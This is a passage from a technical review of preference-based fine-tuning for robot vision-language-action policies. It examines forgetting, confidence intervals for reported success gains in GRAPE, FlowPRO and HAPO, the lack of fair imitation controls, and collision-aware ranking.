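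Once the preferred chunk's reward is positive, the regularizer opposes imitation of that chunk. With these weights, it can cancel at most 29% of the imitation gradient, or 58% for demonstrations, where it counts twice because FlowPRO uses each demonstration as both the preferred and the rejected chunk. The regularizer can therefore slow imitation but never reverse it. In a real comparison, the rejected chunk has no imitation term, so the regularizer is the only part of the loss that keeps that chunk's reward from falling without limit.

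### What each term contributes

Wu and colleagues tested the terms on one task, packing two cosmetic containers into a holder. After one round of training, each policy made 100 attempts with the containers in the usual area and 100 with them in places the demonstrations had not covered. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training loss | Usual positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13 | 5 |
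| DPO and imitation | 87 | 70 |
| Imitation alone | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and regularizer, no imitation | 88 | 81 |
| Full RPRO | 94 | 91 |

Plain DPO nearly destroyed the skill. Adding imitation restored most of it, but the policy did no better than one trained with imitation alone. Wu and colleagues explain that imitation kept the preferred action's reward high while the rejected action's reward fell without limit, which distorted the actions the policy generated.

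The comparisons did help when the regularizer was also included. The full loss beat imitation alone by 4 percentage points in the usual positions, which could be chance, and by 16 points in the new ones, which is about three standard errors. It beat the version without imitation by 6 points in the usual positions and 10 in the new ones. Both additions therefore seem useful, although the evidence comes from one task and one round.

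Plain DPO may not always be this destructive. Liu trained π0.5 with a similar DPO loss and saw no visible damage, but for at most 500 steps, while one round of FlowPRO lasts 25,000. FlowPRO's comparisons also cancel out everywhere except on the failed path, so if Wu and colleagues gave every loss the same batches, plain DPO received no signal from the demonstrations.

The value of $\beta$ also matters. Vatsa and colleagues varied it while training a diffusion policy to pass obstacles on the left. With very small values, the updates were too aggressive, and the robot moved less smoothly and collided with things. With $\beta=1$, the policy kept its old behavior. A value of 0.1 worked best, though they tested this on only one task and with their own loss.

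### Forgetting what the comparisons leave out

RPRO's loss terms apply only to situations in the training data. If the data contains no drawers, the loss stays the same however badly the policy handles them. But the policy uses the same weights to grasp eggplants and open drawers, so an update meant to improve its grasping can also change how it opens drawers.

Xia and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem by changing the scene in three RoboMimic tasks. They moved the peg in the square-nut task to random positions, changed the background of the stacking task from white to gray, and gave the red blocks in the assembly task a wooden texture. For each altered scene, they fine-tuned OpenVLA on 20 attempts with human interventions and 20 demonstrations from the original scene. They tested whether the policy could still do the task in the original scene. The table shows success rates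 in percent, and the last column gives the average for the altered scenes.

| Method | Square | Stack three | Three-piece assembly | Original mean | Altered mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 28 | 46 | 44 | 39.3 | 21.3 |
| DAgger | 16 | 46 | 30 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| Sirius | 18 | 48 | 18 | 28.0 | 18.7 |
| DPO | 20 | 50 | 30 | 33.3 | 14.0 |
| TPO | 30 | 36 | 40 | 35.3 | 19.3 |
| KTO | 30 | 46 | 42 | 39.3 | 24.0 |
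| HAPO | 34 | 62 | 40 | 45.3 | 28.0 |

DAgger and Sirius, which imitate the corrections, lost 8.6 and 11.3 percentage points in the original scenes. DPO lost 6 points and TPO lost 4, while KTO stayed level and HAPO gained 6. Xia and colleagues credit the reference policy for the smaller losses among the preference methods. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO and TPO also have a reference policy and still got worse. DPO also did worse than the base policy in the altered scenes, so its loss in the original scenes didn't come with a gain in the altered ones. Its rejected actions were artificial noise rather than real mistakes, which may have contributed to its poor results.

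These differences are uncertain. If each rate comes from 50 trials, as the even-numbered percentages suggest, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Only the decline under Sirius would then reach two standard errors. HAPO gained mainly on the stacking task and lost 4 points on assembly. The test also makes retention easy, because the old and new scenes involve the same task and half the training episodes came from the old scene.

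Xia and colleagues also trained π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs compressed action chunks as tokens. TPO lowered its success rate from 68% to 48% on the coffee task and from 64% to 52% on stacking, while HAPO raised the two rates to 76% and 74%. The average drop of 16 points under TPO is a little over two standard errors with 50 trials per task. The preference data covered both tasks, so TPO damaged skills it was training rather than making the policy forget tasks missing from the data. TPO had raised OpenVLA's success on the same two tasks by 10 and 8 points, so a loss that helps one policy can harm another, even when both output tokens.

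### Does distance from the old policy predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the robot policy OpenVLA in SimplerEnv to pick up a can, then measured how well it could still open and close drawers. The can started at one of 100 positions on a grid. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten successful attempts per position from RT-1, an older robot policy. For reinforcement learning, OpenVLA made five attempts per position in each iteration and received a reward only for success, with no KL penalty.

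With reinforcement learning, the policy got better at picking up the can and remained almost as good with drawers. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar success with the can but lost much more of the drawer skill. The comparison used the policies with the best trade-offs between the two skills, chosen from training runs with many combinations of learning rate and batch size.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy. They measure the forward KL divergence from the original policy to the fine-tuned one, using only inputs from the new task, and claim that this divergence predicts how much the model forgets. A developer could therefore use the can data alone to estimate the risk to the robot's drawer skills.

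Their strongest evidence comes from a small image classifier. It was trained on two tasks together, recognizing clothes and telling odd digits from even ones, and then on the digits alone. It answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many ways of answering were equally accurate. Across about 500 training runs for each method, the forward KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, and the reverse divergence explained 93%. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

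They also controlled the divergence directly by calculating which perfectly accurate labelling was closest to the original network's answers and using it for supervised training. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. A network trained to imitate one that had learned through reinforcement learning showed the same trade-off as its teacher. In this setting, the trade-off depended on the final network rather than the algorithm used to train it.

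The relationship was weaker in language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. For the robot, Shenfeld and colleagues report the trade-off between the can and drawer tasks, but not how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. That KL divergence predicts forgetting in VLAs is plausible but still needs a direct test. The comparison between the two training methods also depends on the demonstrations. RT-1 may pick up a can in ways that OpenVLA rarely would, in which case imitating RT-1 requires a larger change to the model than imitating OpenVLA's own successes.

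In one of their language experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues compared a preference loss with three other ways of training a model on science questions. Two of the four methods used the model's own answers, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without. The other two used stored answers from outside sources. These were ordinary imitation and SimPO, a preference loss that does not use a reference policy. The model forgot about as much with SimPO as with imitation, and less with both methods that used its own answers. Training on the model's own current behaviour therefore protected the old skills, while learning from bad examples did not.

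This suggests that the source of a preference pair affects forgetting. Zhang and colleagues pair the policy's own attempts, which start close to what it already does but become outdated as it trains on them. In FlowPRO, the preferred behaviour comes from a human operator and may be far from anything the policy would have produced. Pairs from another robot policy, such as the Octo attempts that Xu and colleagues used to train OpenVLA, may be even further away. The robot experiment in *RL's Razor* didn't include a preference loss, so the link between pair source and forgetting is still a prediction.

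Forgetting was less serious in some other studies. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs with reinforcement learning on one LIBERO task after another. Success on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 0.3 percentage points in the Spatial group and 1.0 in the Object group, and it rose by 2.4 in the Long group. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

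However, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) finds severe forgetting when VLAs learn from a sequence of real-world demonstration sets, and argues that existing tests overstate their robustness. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that vision-language models still forget under reinforcement learning when they learn a varied series of reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning thus seems to reduce forgetting in some settings but not to prevent it in general.

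### Which remedies have researchers isolated?

An imitation term is the best-supported protection against over-optimization. When Wu and colleagues removed the term but kept the regularizer, success fell from 94% to 88% in the usual positions and from 91% to 81% in new ones. Shan and colleagues found that continuing to imitate the original data kept small diffusion policies from deteriorating. However, an imitation term may weaken the policy's response to the comparisons. Vatsa and colleagues tested CPO, which has an imitation term, on an obstacle task. It kept the success rate close to its original level but steered the policy toward the preferred route less than RoDiF did, and they suspect that the imitation term was the reason.

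None of these tests shows that imitation preserves skill at other tasks. Whether it does depends on which data the policy imitates. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with DAgger imitated demonstrations from the original scenes along with the corrections, and it still got worse in those scenes.

Replay mixes old data into the new training batches. Wu and colleagues take 20% of each batch from the original demonstrations in the first round. In later rounds, 15% comes from the demonstrations and another 15% from earlier corrections, so that the policy doesn't relearn mistakes it has already unlearned. They did not test the method without this old data, so its contribution is unknown.

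Comparing their two DAgger baselines hints at a trade-off. Ordinary DAgger adds the corrections to the pool of demonstrations, which for the cosmetics task means 40 new recordings among 773 old ones in the first round. The other version gives the corrections 80% of each batch in that round and 70% later, and its final success rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher. Giving old data a smaller share evidently helped on the task the researchers measured, but they did not test whether it made the policy worse at other tasks. Replaying the demonstrations also can't protect the many other skills that π0 learned in pretraining, because each set covers a single task.

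Hu and colleagues compared training with and without replay, but for reinforcement learning. Replay did not reduce forgetting of earlier tasks in any of the three LIBERO groups. On tasks left out of fine-tuning, the success rate in the Spatial group was 49.2% with replay and 57.1% without it. In the Object group, it was 26.7% with replay and 25.4% without. But the policies forgot very little even without replay, so there was almost no forgetting for replay to reduce. Replay could still help in preference training on stored pairs.

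It is doubtful that renewing the reference policy prevents this loss of skills. Wu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues replace the reference with the latest policy at the start of each round. This keeps each round's change small and may keep the flow-matching surrogate more accurate, but training no longer keeps the policy close to the original. Suppose each round makes a useful movement a fifth less likely. The drop is modest relative to each new reference, but after three rounds the movement is only about half as likely as it was at the start. Neither group compared a renewed reference with a fixed one.

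Some evidence for KL penalties toward the original model comes from outside preference learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Video PreTraining, a 2022 project in which an agent learned first from videos and then from rewards. Without the penalty, the agent's performance improved at first and then collapsed, which the researchers attributed to forgetting. In preference learning, the nearest equivalent is the regularizer in RPRO. Adding it to DPO and imitation raised success from 87% to 94% in the usual positions and from 70% to 91% in the new ones. As with the imitation term, its separate effect has been measured only on the trained task.

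Low-rank updates (LoRA) leave the original weights frozen. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to turn a vision-language model into a robot policy while preserving its general understanding of images and text. They argue that models forget because robot data looks so different from the internet data used to pretrain them. They therefore wrote the robot's actions as ordinary language, which made small updates enough.

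Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of LoRA more directly. Forgetting increased significantly when they removed any one of three ingredients: the large pretrained model, LoRA, or training on the policy's own current attempts. Preference methods that train on stored pairs lack the third ingredient, so LoRA may not protect a policy as well under those methods. Another reason for caution is that weight changes were only weakly related to forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier. If their account is right, LoRA helps only to the extent that it keeps the policy's behaviour close to the original. Xia and colleagues used LoRA to train their base policy but did not compare it with full fine-tuning.

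### Skills that nobody tests

Most preference studies would not detect even severe forgetting, because a policy could pass their tests after losing an unrelated skill, such as opening a drawer. Wu and colleagues include old data partly to prevent forgetting, but they test each policy only on the task it trained for, and their new conditions change only the positions of the objects. Xia and colleagues test the policy again in the original scene but not on a different task. Zhang and colleagues test unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, which shows how well an improvement carries over to similar tasks.

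Hu and colleagues used a better test. They measured success before and after fine-tuning on tasks that the policy could already do to some extent but was never trained on. In the Spatial group, success rose from 51.5% to 57.1%, so training on some tasks had improved others. Repeating this measurement after preference training would require more test attempts but no new comparisons. Measuring before the imitation stage as well would show which stage caused any loss. Wu and colleagues train their base policies for 60,000 steps on demonstrations of a single task, so some pretrained skills may be gone before the first comparison.

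## How large are the gains in success, and how far can they be trusted?

Reported gains on the tasks researchers test can look very large. Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that GRAPE raised success by 51.79% on tasks the policy had trained on and by 58.20% on unseen tasks (60.36% in the paper's first version, from November 2024). These are relative gains. On the real arm, success at the trained tasks rose from 45% to 67.5%, a gain of 22.5 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms.

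### Where GRAPE's headline figures come from

The 51.79% gain is the average of two relative gains, 50% on the real arm and 53.57% in SimplerEnv, where success rose from 28% to 43%. Those two success rates are rounded from four-task averages of 27.5% before training and 42.5% after it. Using the unrounded rates would make the average gain 52.27%, so the decimals in 51.79% are not meaningful.

The average also leaves out LIBERO, where the policy had been trained on every task and the relative gain was only 7.4%. Including LIBERO as a third term would lower the average to 37%.

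For unseen tasks, the calculation uses more categories. The table shows the results on the real arm from the February 2025 version, which added a baseline that applies DPO to preferences defined at each step. Each policy attempted each of 30 tasks ten times. Success rates are in percent, and the last two columns compare TPO with SFT.

| Test on the real arm | Trials | SFT | Step-wise DPO | TPO | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
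|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 40 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 50% |
| New backgrounds and distracting objects | 80 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 57% |
| New objects | 40 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 | 110% |
| Other actions | 70 | 24.3 | 30.0 | 35.7 | 11.4 | 47% |
| Reworded instructions | 40 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 11% |
| Spatial instructions (left, right) | 30 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 133% |
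| All tasks | 300 | 32.3 | 39.3 | 50.3 | 18.0 | 56% |

The relative gains average 71.7% in the five unseen categories and 44.7% in SimplerEnv's three unseen categories. The mean of these two averages is 58.2%. The same calculation on the first version's results gives about 57%, not 60.36%.

Averaging relative gains gives more weight to improvements in categories where the policy started out badly. With spatial instructions, successes rose from 6 to 14 out of 30, a relative gain of 133%. Across all 260 attempts at unseen tasks, successes rose from 79 to 124, a relative gain of 57%, compared with 71.7% when the gains are averaged by category.

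The absolute gains are easier to interpret. In the first version, the average success rate over all categories on the real arm rose 19 points, from 33.3% to 52.3%. The later version added two towel-folding tasks, on which both policies mostly failed, and the gain was 18 points.

On LIBERO, the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported an average gain of 2.7 points, and the later version reported 5.5 points, from 74.7% to 80.2%. They used fine-tuned policies released by OpenVLA's developers, who had published an average of 76.5%. Measured from that score, the later version's gain would be 3.7 points. The preference data for LIBERO consisted of only 20 recordings.

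GRAPE beat step-wise DPO by an average of 16.6% in the two simulators, not the 33.14% that Zhang and colleagues report. They mistakenly gave the sum of the relative gains, which were 27.9% in SimplerEnv and 5.2% on LIBERO.

### How new were the unseen tasks?

Some of the tasks labeled "unseen" may not have been entirely new. The "other actions" category consists of pressing buttons, knocking objects over and folding towels, but the demonstrations for SFT included 50 recordings of button pressing and 50 of knocking things over. The preference data covered three button tasks and two knocking tasks, the same numbers as in the first version's test. Zhang and colleagues describe adding background noise and distracting objects to create unseen button scenes, so the test scenes differed, but the actions were familiar.

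A similar problem may affect the SimplerEnv results. The preference set has 80 attempts, five per task, which implies 16 tasks, but only four tasks count as trained. The other 12 may have come from the variations that the test treats as unseen. If so, part of the gain on unseen tasks is real but reflects improvement on tasks in the preference data, which makes it weaker evidence of generalization.

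Success rates also don't show where the remaining failures occur. After the first round in SimplerEnv, the policy grasped the object in 67% of attempts but completed the task in 43%, so it often failed after a successful grasp. With reworded instructions on the real arm, the grasp rate fell from 65% to 55% while the success rate rose from 45% to 50%.

### How much could be chance?

Suppose a policy succeeds in a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ attempts before preference training and in a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ attempts after it. An approximate 95% interval for the gain is

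$$(p_2-p_1)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In GRAPE's real-arm tests on trained tasks, the robot succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts before training and 27 of 40 after it, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The standard error is 10.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 22.5 plus or minus 21.2 points, or about 1 to 44 points. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain. The interval for the relative gain is roughly 0% to 125%. One task, putting corn in a bowl, went from two successes to seven, accounting for five of the nine extra successes.

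The table gives the same calculation for several results. The last row compares FlowPRO with an imitation baseline instead of the starting policy, for reasons explained below.

| Result | Trials per policy | Baseline (%) | With preferences (%) | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE, real arm, trained tasks | 40 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 1 to 44 |
| GRAPE, real arm, all 30 tasks | 300 | 32.3 | 50.3 | 18.0 | 10 to 26 |
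| GRAPE, SimplerEnv, trained tasks | 200 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 6 to 24 |
| HAPO, real arm, original scene | 20 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 20.0 | −6 to 46 |
| HAPO, real arm, four scenes | 80 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 10 to 40 |
| FlowPRO, four tasks, two base policies | 800 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 6.8 | 4 to 9 |

GRAPE's gain over all 30 tasks is well beyond what chance would explain, and it is spread widely across them. In the first version, TPO had more successes than SFT on 22 of the 28 real tasks, the same number on three and fewer on three. The advantage over step-wise DPO is 11 points, with an interval of 3 to 19.

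HAPO's best-known real-robot result, a rise in success from 65% to 85%, is compatible with no improvement. Tests in three altered scenes give stronger evidence of a gain over the base policy. Xia and colleagues moved the peg in one scene, changed the tablecloth from white to brown in another, and replaced the black peg with a green one in the third. In the last two, HAPO succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts and the base policy in 7. Across the original and altered scenes, HAPO succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts, TPO in 36, and the base policy in 25. HAPO's lead over TPO is still uncertain, with an interval of about −4 to 27 percentage points.

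These intervals cover only chance variation in the test attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained their real-arm policy on 15 preference pairs per round, and another 15 pairs might have produced a noticeably better or worse policy. More test attempts with the same policy would not measure that difference. But they placed the objects in the same starting positions for every policy, which removes some of the noise, so the true intervals may be a little narrower than the formula suggests.

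Wu and colleagues address part of the problem by training each method with three random seeds. The standard deviation of the success rates across seeds was 1.0 to 3.4 points, about what chance alone would produce when testing each policy 100 times. Random variation in training therefore seems to have mattered little. However, the seeds changed only the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the results don't show how much success would vary if a different operator supplied the corrections.

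Their significance tests use 100 attempts for each combination of method, task and base policy, although three seeds with 100 attempts each make 300. The table above also uses 100, which gives a wider interval than 300 would, but the interval still excludes zero by a large margin.

### What would the corrections achieve without a preference loss?

A gain over the starting policy doesn't show that the preference loss caused it, because preference training usually adds new data as well. In FlowPRO, a person demonstrates the right movement at the points where the policy fails, and a policy that only imitated those demonstrations would also improve. Extra training and changes to the mix of data in each batch can also help. To credit the preference loss, a study needs a control policy trained only to imitate the same corrections, mixed in the same proportions.

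Wu and colleagues built such a control, called DAgger-Buffered. Unlike their ordinary DAgger baseline, it gives the corrections the same large share of each batch as FlowPRO does. According to its formula, it also imitates the synthetic paths that FlowPRO constructs from failed states back to the human correction, and leaves out only the rejected actions.

The table shows success rates in percent after three rounds, averaged over three seeds.

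| Base policy and task | DAgger | DAgger-Buffered | TPO | FlowPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, packing cosmetics | 88 | 90 | 92 | 99 |
| π0, capping a pen | 83 | 89 | 94 | 98 |
| π0, inserting a USB plug | 80 | 85 | 87 | 92 |
| π0, packing a pencil case | 83 | 89 | 88 | 93 |
| π0.5, packing cosmetics | 86 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| π0.5, capping a pen | 86 | 92 | 93 | 99 |
| π0.5, inserting a USB plug | 82 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
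| π0.5, packing a pencil case | 85 | 87 | 90 | 93 |
| Mean | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 96.0 |

FlowPRO beat ordinary DAgger by an average of 11.9 points. The buffered control accounts for 5.1 of these, so more than two fifths of the advantage came from giving the corrections more weight. The remaining 6.8 points are the best estimate of what the preference terms added. They did so in all eight combinations, by 4 to 9 points. (FlowPRO also beat a method that conditions the policy on good and bad labels, though by less.)

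FlowPRO was compared with a control that already succeeded in 89.3% of attempts, which left little room for a gain as large as GRAPE's percentages. Its gain of 6.8 points reduced failures from 10.8% to 4.0%, a reduction of 63%, but increased success by only 7.6% in relative terms. On a production line, where a person has to deal with every failure, the reduction in failures would matter more.

It is unclear whether the methods compared were trained on identical data. Wu and colleagues describe the two DAgger baselines as using the same human corrections, but they also describe each round's policy making new attempts, which an operator then corrects. If so, the methods would make different mistakes from the second round on and receive different corrections, so they would share a procedure and a budget but not identical data. The single-round test of the loss terms described earlier avoids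 this problem, and the full loss beat imitation there too.

GRAPE has no equivalent control. Its SFT baseline never trained on the new attempts, whereas the TPO policy learned from the best of them. A fair control would be a policy trained to imitate the 15 preferred trajectories for the same number of steps. Step-wise DPO can't serve as this control because it is also a preference loss. The 18-point gain on the real arm is therefore good evidence for the whole procedure (new attempts, ranking and TPO), but it doesn't show how much the rejected attempts contributed.

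Xia and colleagues include DAgger as a comparison. It scored slightly below the base policy in simulation and succeeded in only 22 of the 80 real attempts, which suggests that HAPO's advantage came from more than the new data. But HAPO also fixes the share of demonstrations, corrections and failures in each batch, while DAgger just mixes the recordings. FlowPRO's results show that such a difference can change the success rate by several points.

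### Why does TPO do well in some papers and badly in others?

Three other groups have used TPO as a baseline. The table compares TPO's success rates with those of the policy it started from, except in the last row, which compares them with those of DAgger-Buffered.

| Study | Policy and test | Without TPO (%) | With TPO (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 29.5 | 43.1 | +13.6 |
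| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA, real arm | 32.3 | 50.3 | +18.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | +2.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | −3.5 |
| Xia and colleagues | OpenVLA, RoboMimic | 40.5 | 41.5 | +1.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | π0-FAST, RoboMimic | 66.0 | 50.0 | −16.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | OpenVLA, real arm | 31.3 | 45.0 | +13.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | π0 and π0.5, real two-armed robot | 89.3 | 91.3 | +2.0 |

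The data probably explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used the policy's own attempts, while Xu and colleagues took their SimplerEnv pairs from Octo. Xia and colleagues divided recordings into good and bad parts according to when a person intervened, then sampled from them at random, which they blame for TPO's instability. Randomly matched parts may also start from different situations, which can bias the comparison.

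The effect also depends on the policy. On the same two tasks, TPO helped OpenVLA but harmed π0-FAST. π0-FAST started with a higher success rate, so it had more room to drop, and its tokens encode chunks of five actions instead of single movements.

A weak starting policy also leaves more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA for SimplerEnv on only 100 recordings generated by Octo, about 2,900 steps in total, and it succeeded at 27.5% of the tasks it was trained on. A round of TPO raised this to 42.5%. Xu and colleagues' OpenVLA reached 41.7% on four SimplerEnv tasks with SFT alone. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, better imitation training would have brought nearly the same benefit as TPO.

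How well each method was tuned is harder to judge from the papers. Zhang and colleagues trained TPO with a learning rate of 0.00002, while Xia and colleagues used 0.00005 for HAPO. A learning rate that suits HAPO, whose gradients shrink when the policy gets a sample badly wrong, could be too high for TPO. All four groups found that their own method beat the alternatives, and researchers naturally spend more time tuning the method they are proposing.

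TPO's good results in FlowPRO are weak evidence about the original loss, because Wu and colleagues added a regularizer and an imitation term to it. Nobody has yet trained several policies on the same pairs while tuning each loss with equal effort, so TPO's average benefit is unknown. It probably depends heavily on how the pairs were made.

### What does a gain on LIBERO mean now?

Zhang and colleagues' score of 80.2% on LIBERO was competitive when they reported it. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which gave OpenVLA continuous outputs, then raised that model's average from 76.5% to 97.1% by imitation alone. This gain of more than 20 points is several times larger than any from preference optimization on this benchmark. π0.5 reaches a similar level, which left Liu's DPO training almost no room for improvement.

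When a policy already succeeds in 98% of attempts, it can gain at most 2 points, so LIBERO can barely distinguish one method from another. To detect an improvement from 98% to 99% with 80% probability, researchers would need about 2,300 attempts per policy, slightly more than the 2,000 in a common LIBERO test with 500 per task group. A gain of half a point from one training run is therefore not evidence that a method is better. Preference results on LIBERO are informative mainly for weaker policies, or when researchers make the tasks harder, as Zhu and colleagues did by adding delays.

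SimplerEnv leaves more room for improvement, since the SFT policies described earlier all scored below 80% on it. But the name covers two robots and several sets of tasks and backgrounds, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

A policy can also score highly on LIBERO without having mastered the tasks. Two benchmarks from 2025 change the familiar scenes and measure how often policies still succeed. One of them, *LIBERO-Plus*, varies seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Policies were most sensitive to changes in the camera angle and starting pose, and modest changes could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but further tests suggested that this was because the policies largely ignored the instruction.

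*LIBERO-PRO* changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Policies that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% in LIBERO-PRO's hardest conditions. Some still made grasping motions after the target object had been replaced by an unrelated one, which suggests that they had memorized movements for particular scenes.

The comparisons used in preference training usually come from the same scenes as the test. If a policy has memorized where a bowl stands, preferring its successful attempts can strengthen that memory and raise its LIBERO score without making it better at finding bowls. Testing the policy on LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-PRO before and after preference training would show whether the gain holds when the camera angle changes or an object is moved. FlowPRO's 16-point advantage over imitation in new positions is encouraging, but it comes from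 a single task.

### A checklist for reading claimed gains

- Convert every percentage into successes before and after training. A relative gain of 50% can mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 60% to 90%.
- Look for the number of attempts per policy. With 20 attempts each, even a gain of 20 points can be chance.
- Check whether the researchers repeated the training, and whether they collected new comparisons when they did. Many test attempts with one trained policy don't show that the method works reliably.
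- Find the control that imitates the same new data in the same proportions. Without one, the gain belongs to the whole procedure, including the data.
- Compare the starting policy's score with other published scores for the same model and tasks. Improving a poorly trained policy is easier.
- Find out which tasks supplied the preference pairs, and whether any of them appear in the test as "unseen".
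- On a benchmark where imitation already exceeds 95%, give more weight to results in altered scenes.

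## Can preferences make a robot safer, faster or smoother?

A success rate doesn't measure how the robot reached the goal. If the arm puts the eggplant in the pot but knocks over a glass on the way, most of the tests described so far count the attempt as a success. A person or program comparing two successful attempts, however, can prefer the one that touched nothing else, finished sooner or moved more smoothly.

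### Making the ranking stricter about collisions

Zhang and colleagues trained three variants of GRAPE: one for task completion, one for safety and one for efficiency. All three rank attempts with the generated cost functions, but they tolerate different things. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write the cost of stage $i$ as

$$C_i=\sum_j w_j\,\max\big(0,\;c_{ij}-\tau_{ij}\big)$$

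where $c_{ij}$ is one measured cost, $w_j$ its weight and $\tau_{ij}$ a threshold below which the cost doesn't count. If the gripper passes 0.04 units from an obstacle, inside the 0.1 units of clearance in their example code, the collision cost is 0.06. With a threshold of 0.05, only 0.01 of that counts, and with a threshold of zero all of it does.

The safety variant uses lower thresholds for the collision costs, and the efficiency variant uses lower thresholds for the path costs. The paper doesn't give the values, and it concedes that tuning thresholds by hand requires expertise and can introduce subjective bias. The example code measures only the gripper's position, so the robot's elbow or a long object in the gripper could hit an obstacle without raising the collision cost.

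The table shows the results from the paper's second version. Collision and success rates are in percent.

| Policy | Real: collisions | Real: steps | Real: success | Simulation: collisions | Simulation: steps | Simulation: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.3 | 142.3 | 34.6 | 66.5 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.8 | 146.1 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 74.5 | 37.0 |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.5 | 125.8 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 38.5 |
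| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6 | 131.7 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 42.5 |

Zhang and colleagues claim a 37.44% reduction in collisions, the average of relative reductions of 44.05% on the real arm and 30.83% in simulation. In the first version of the paper, they claimed 44.31%, close to the figure for the real arm alone.

The paper doesn't define how collisions were counted. It matters whether contact with the target counts, since a robot has to touch an object to pick it up, and whether a person or a sensor identified collisions. The simulated success rates match those of the four trained SimplerEnv tasks, so each simulated rate probably comes from 200 attempts. The real success rates for SFT and task completion differ from the 32.3% and 50.3% in the main real-arm test, which suggests different trials or a different way of averaging.

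Comparing the safety variant with SFT overstates the effect of the safety costs, because training for task completion also reduced collisions. A policy that grasps more accurately probably bumps into fewer things. On the real arm, the task-completion variant's collision rate was 14.7 percentage points lower than SFT's, and the safety variant's was another 8.8 points lower. In simulation, the corresponding drops were 7 and 13.5 points, and the second is about 2.7 standard errors with 200 attempts per variant. The safety variant succeeded less often than the task-completion variant, by 4.2 points on the real arm and 5.5 in simulation, though the simulated difference could be chance.

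On the real arm, the efficiency variant needed 12% fewer steps than SFT but collided in 58.5% of attempts, about 20 percentage points more than the task-completion variant. In simulation, it collided slightly less often than the task-completion variant, so speed doesn't always lead to more collisions.

Zhang and colleagues show the conflict between objectives in a task where a robot had to put a white box into a black pot with an obstacle between them. The SFT policy failed. The variant optimized for task completion put the box in the pot but hit the obstacle on the way, while the variant optimized for safety went around the obstacle and also completed the task.

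These differences are hard to explain, because the costs have so little weight in the published score that changing a threshold should alter very few of the roughly 16 pairs in a simulated training round. As with the test that removed the costs altogether, the code may scale the costs differently from the published score, or chance in training may explain part of the difference.

### Why fewer collisions is not a guarantee

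Even the safety variant collided in about 30% of real attempts and 46% of simulated ones. Reducing these average rates further would help, but it would not set a limit on collisions.

Ranking attempts on a single scale means trading safety against success. Under GRAPE's published weights, an attempt that hits an obstacle and finishes ranks above one that fails without hitting anything, unless their log-likelihoods differ by about 200. The policy then learns to accept collisions in order to succeed. A developer can give the safety terms more weight, but if the weight is too high, the best-ranked attempt may be one in which the arm barely moves.

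Rare harms also seldom appear in the preference pairs. Suppose the arm swings into a person's space once in 1,000 attempts. The 75 attempts that Zhang and colleagues collected for one round on the real arm would have a 7% chance of including such an event, and it would enter the loss only if it ranked last among the five attempts at its task. Testing could easily miss the event too. A test of 300 attempts would miss it about three times in four, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 attempts.

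Preference training only changes how likely the policy is to generate each action. After training, the robot executes whatever action the policy generates, and nothing checks that action against a rule. If training reduces a dangerous movement from one attempt in 100 to one in 1,000, a robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day will still make that movement about once a day.

### Training with an explicit limit

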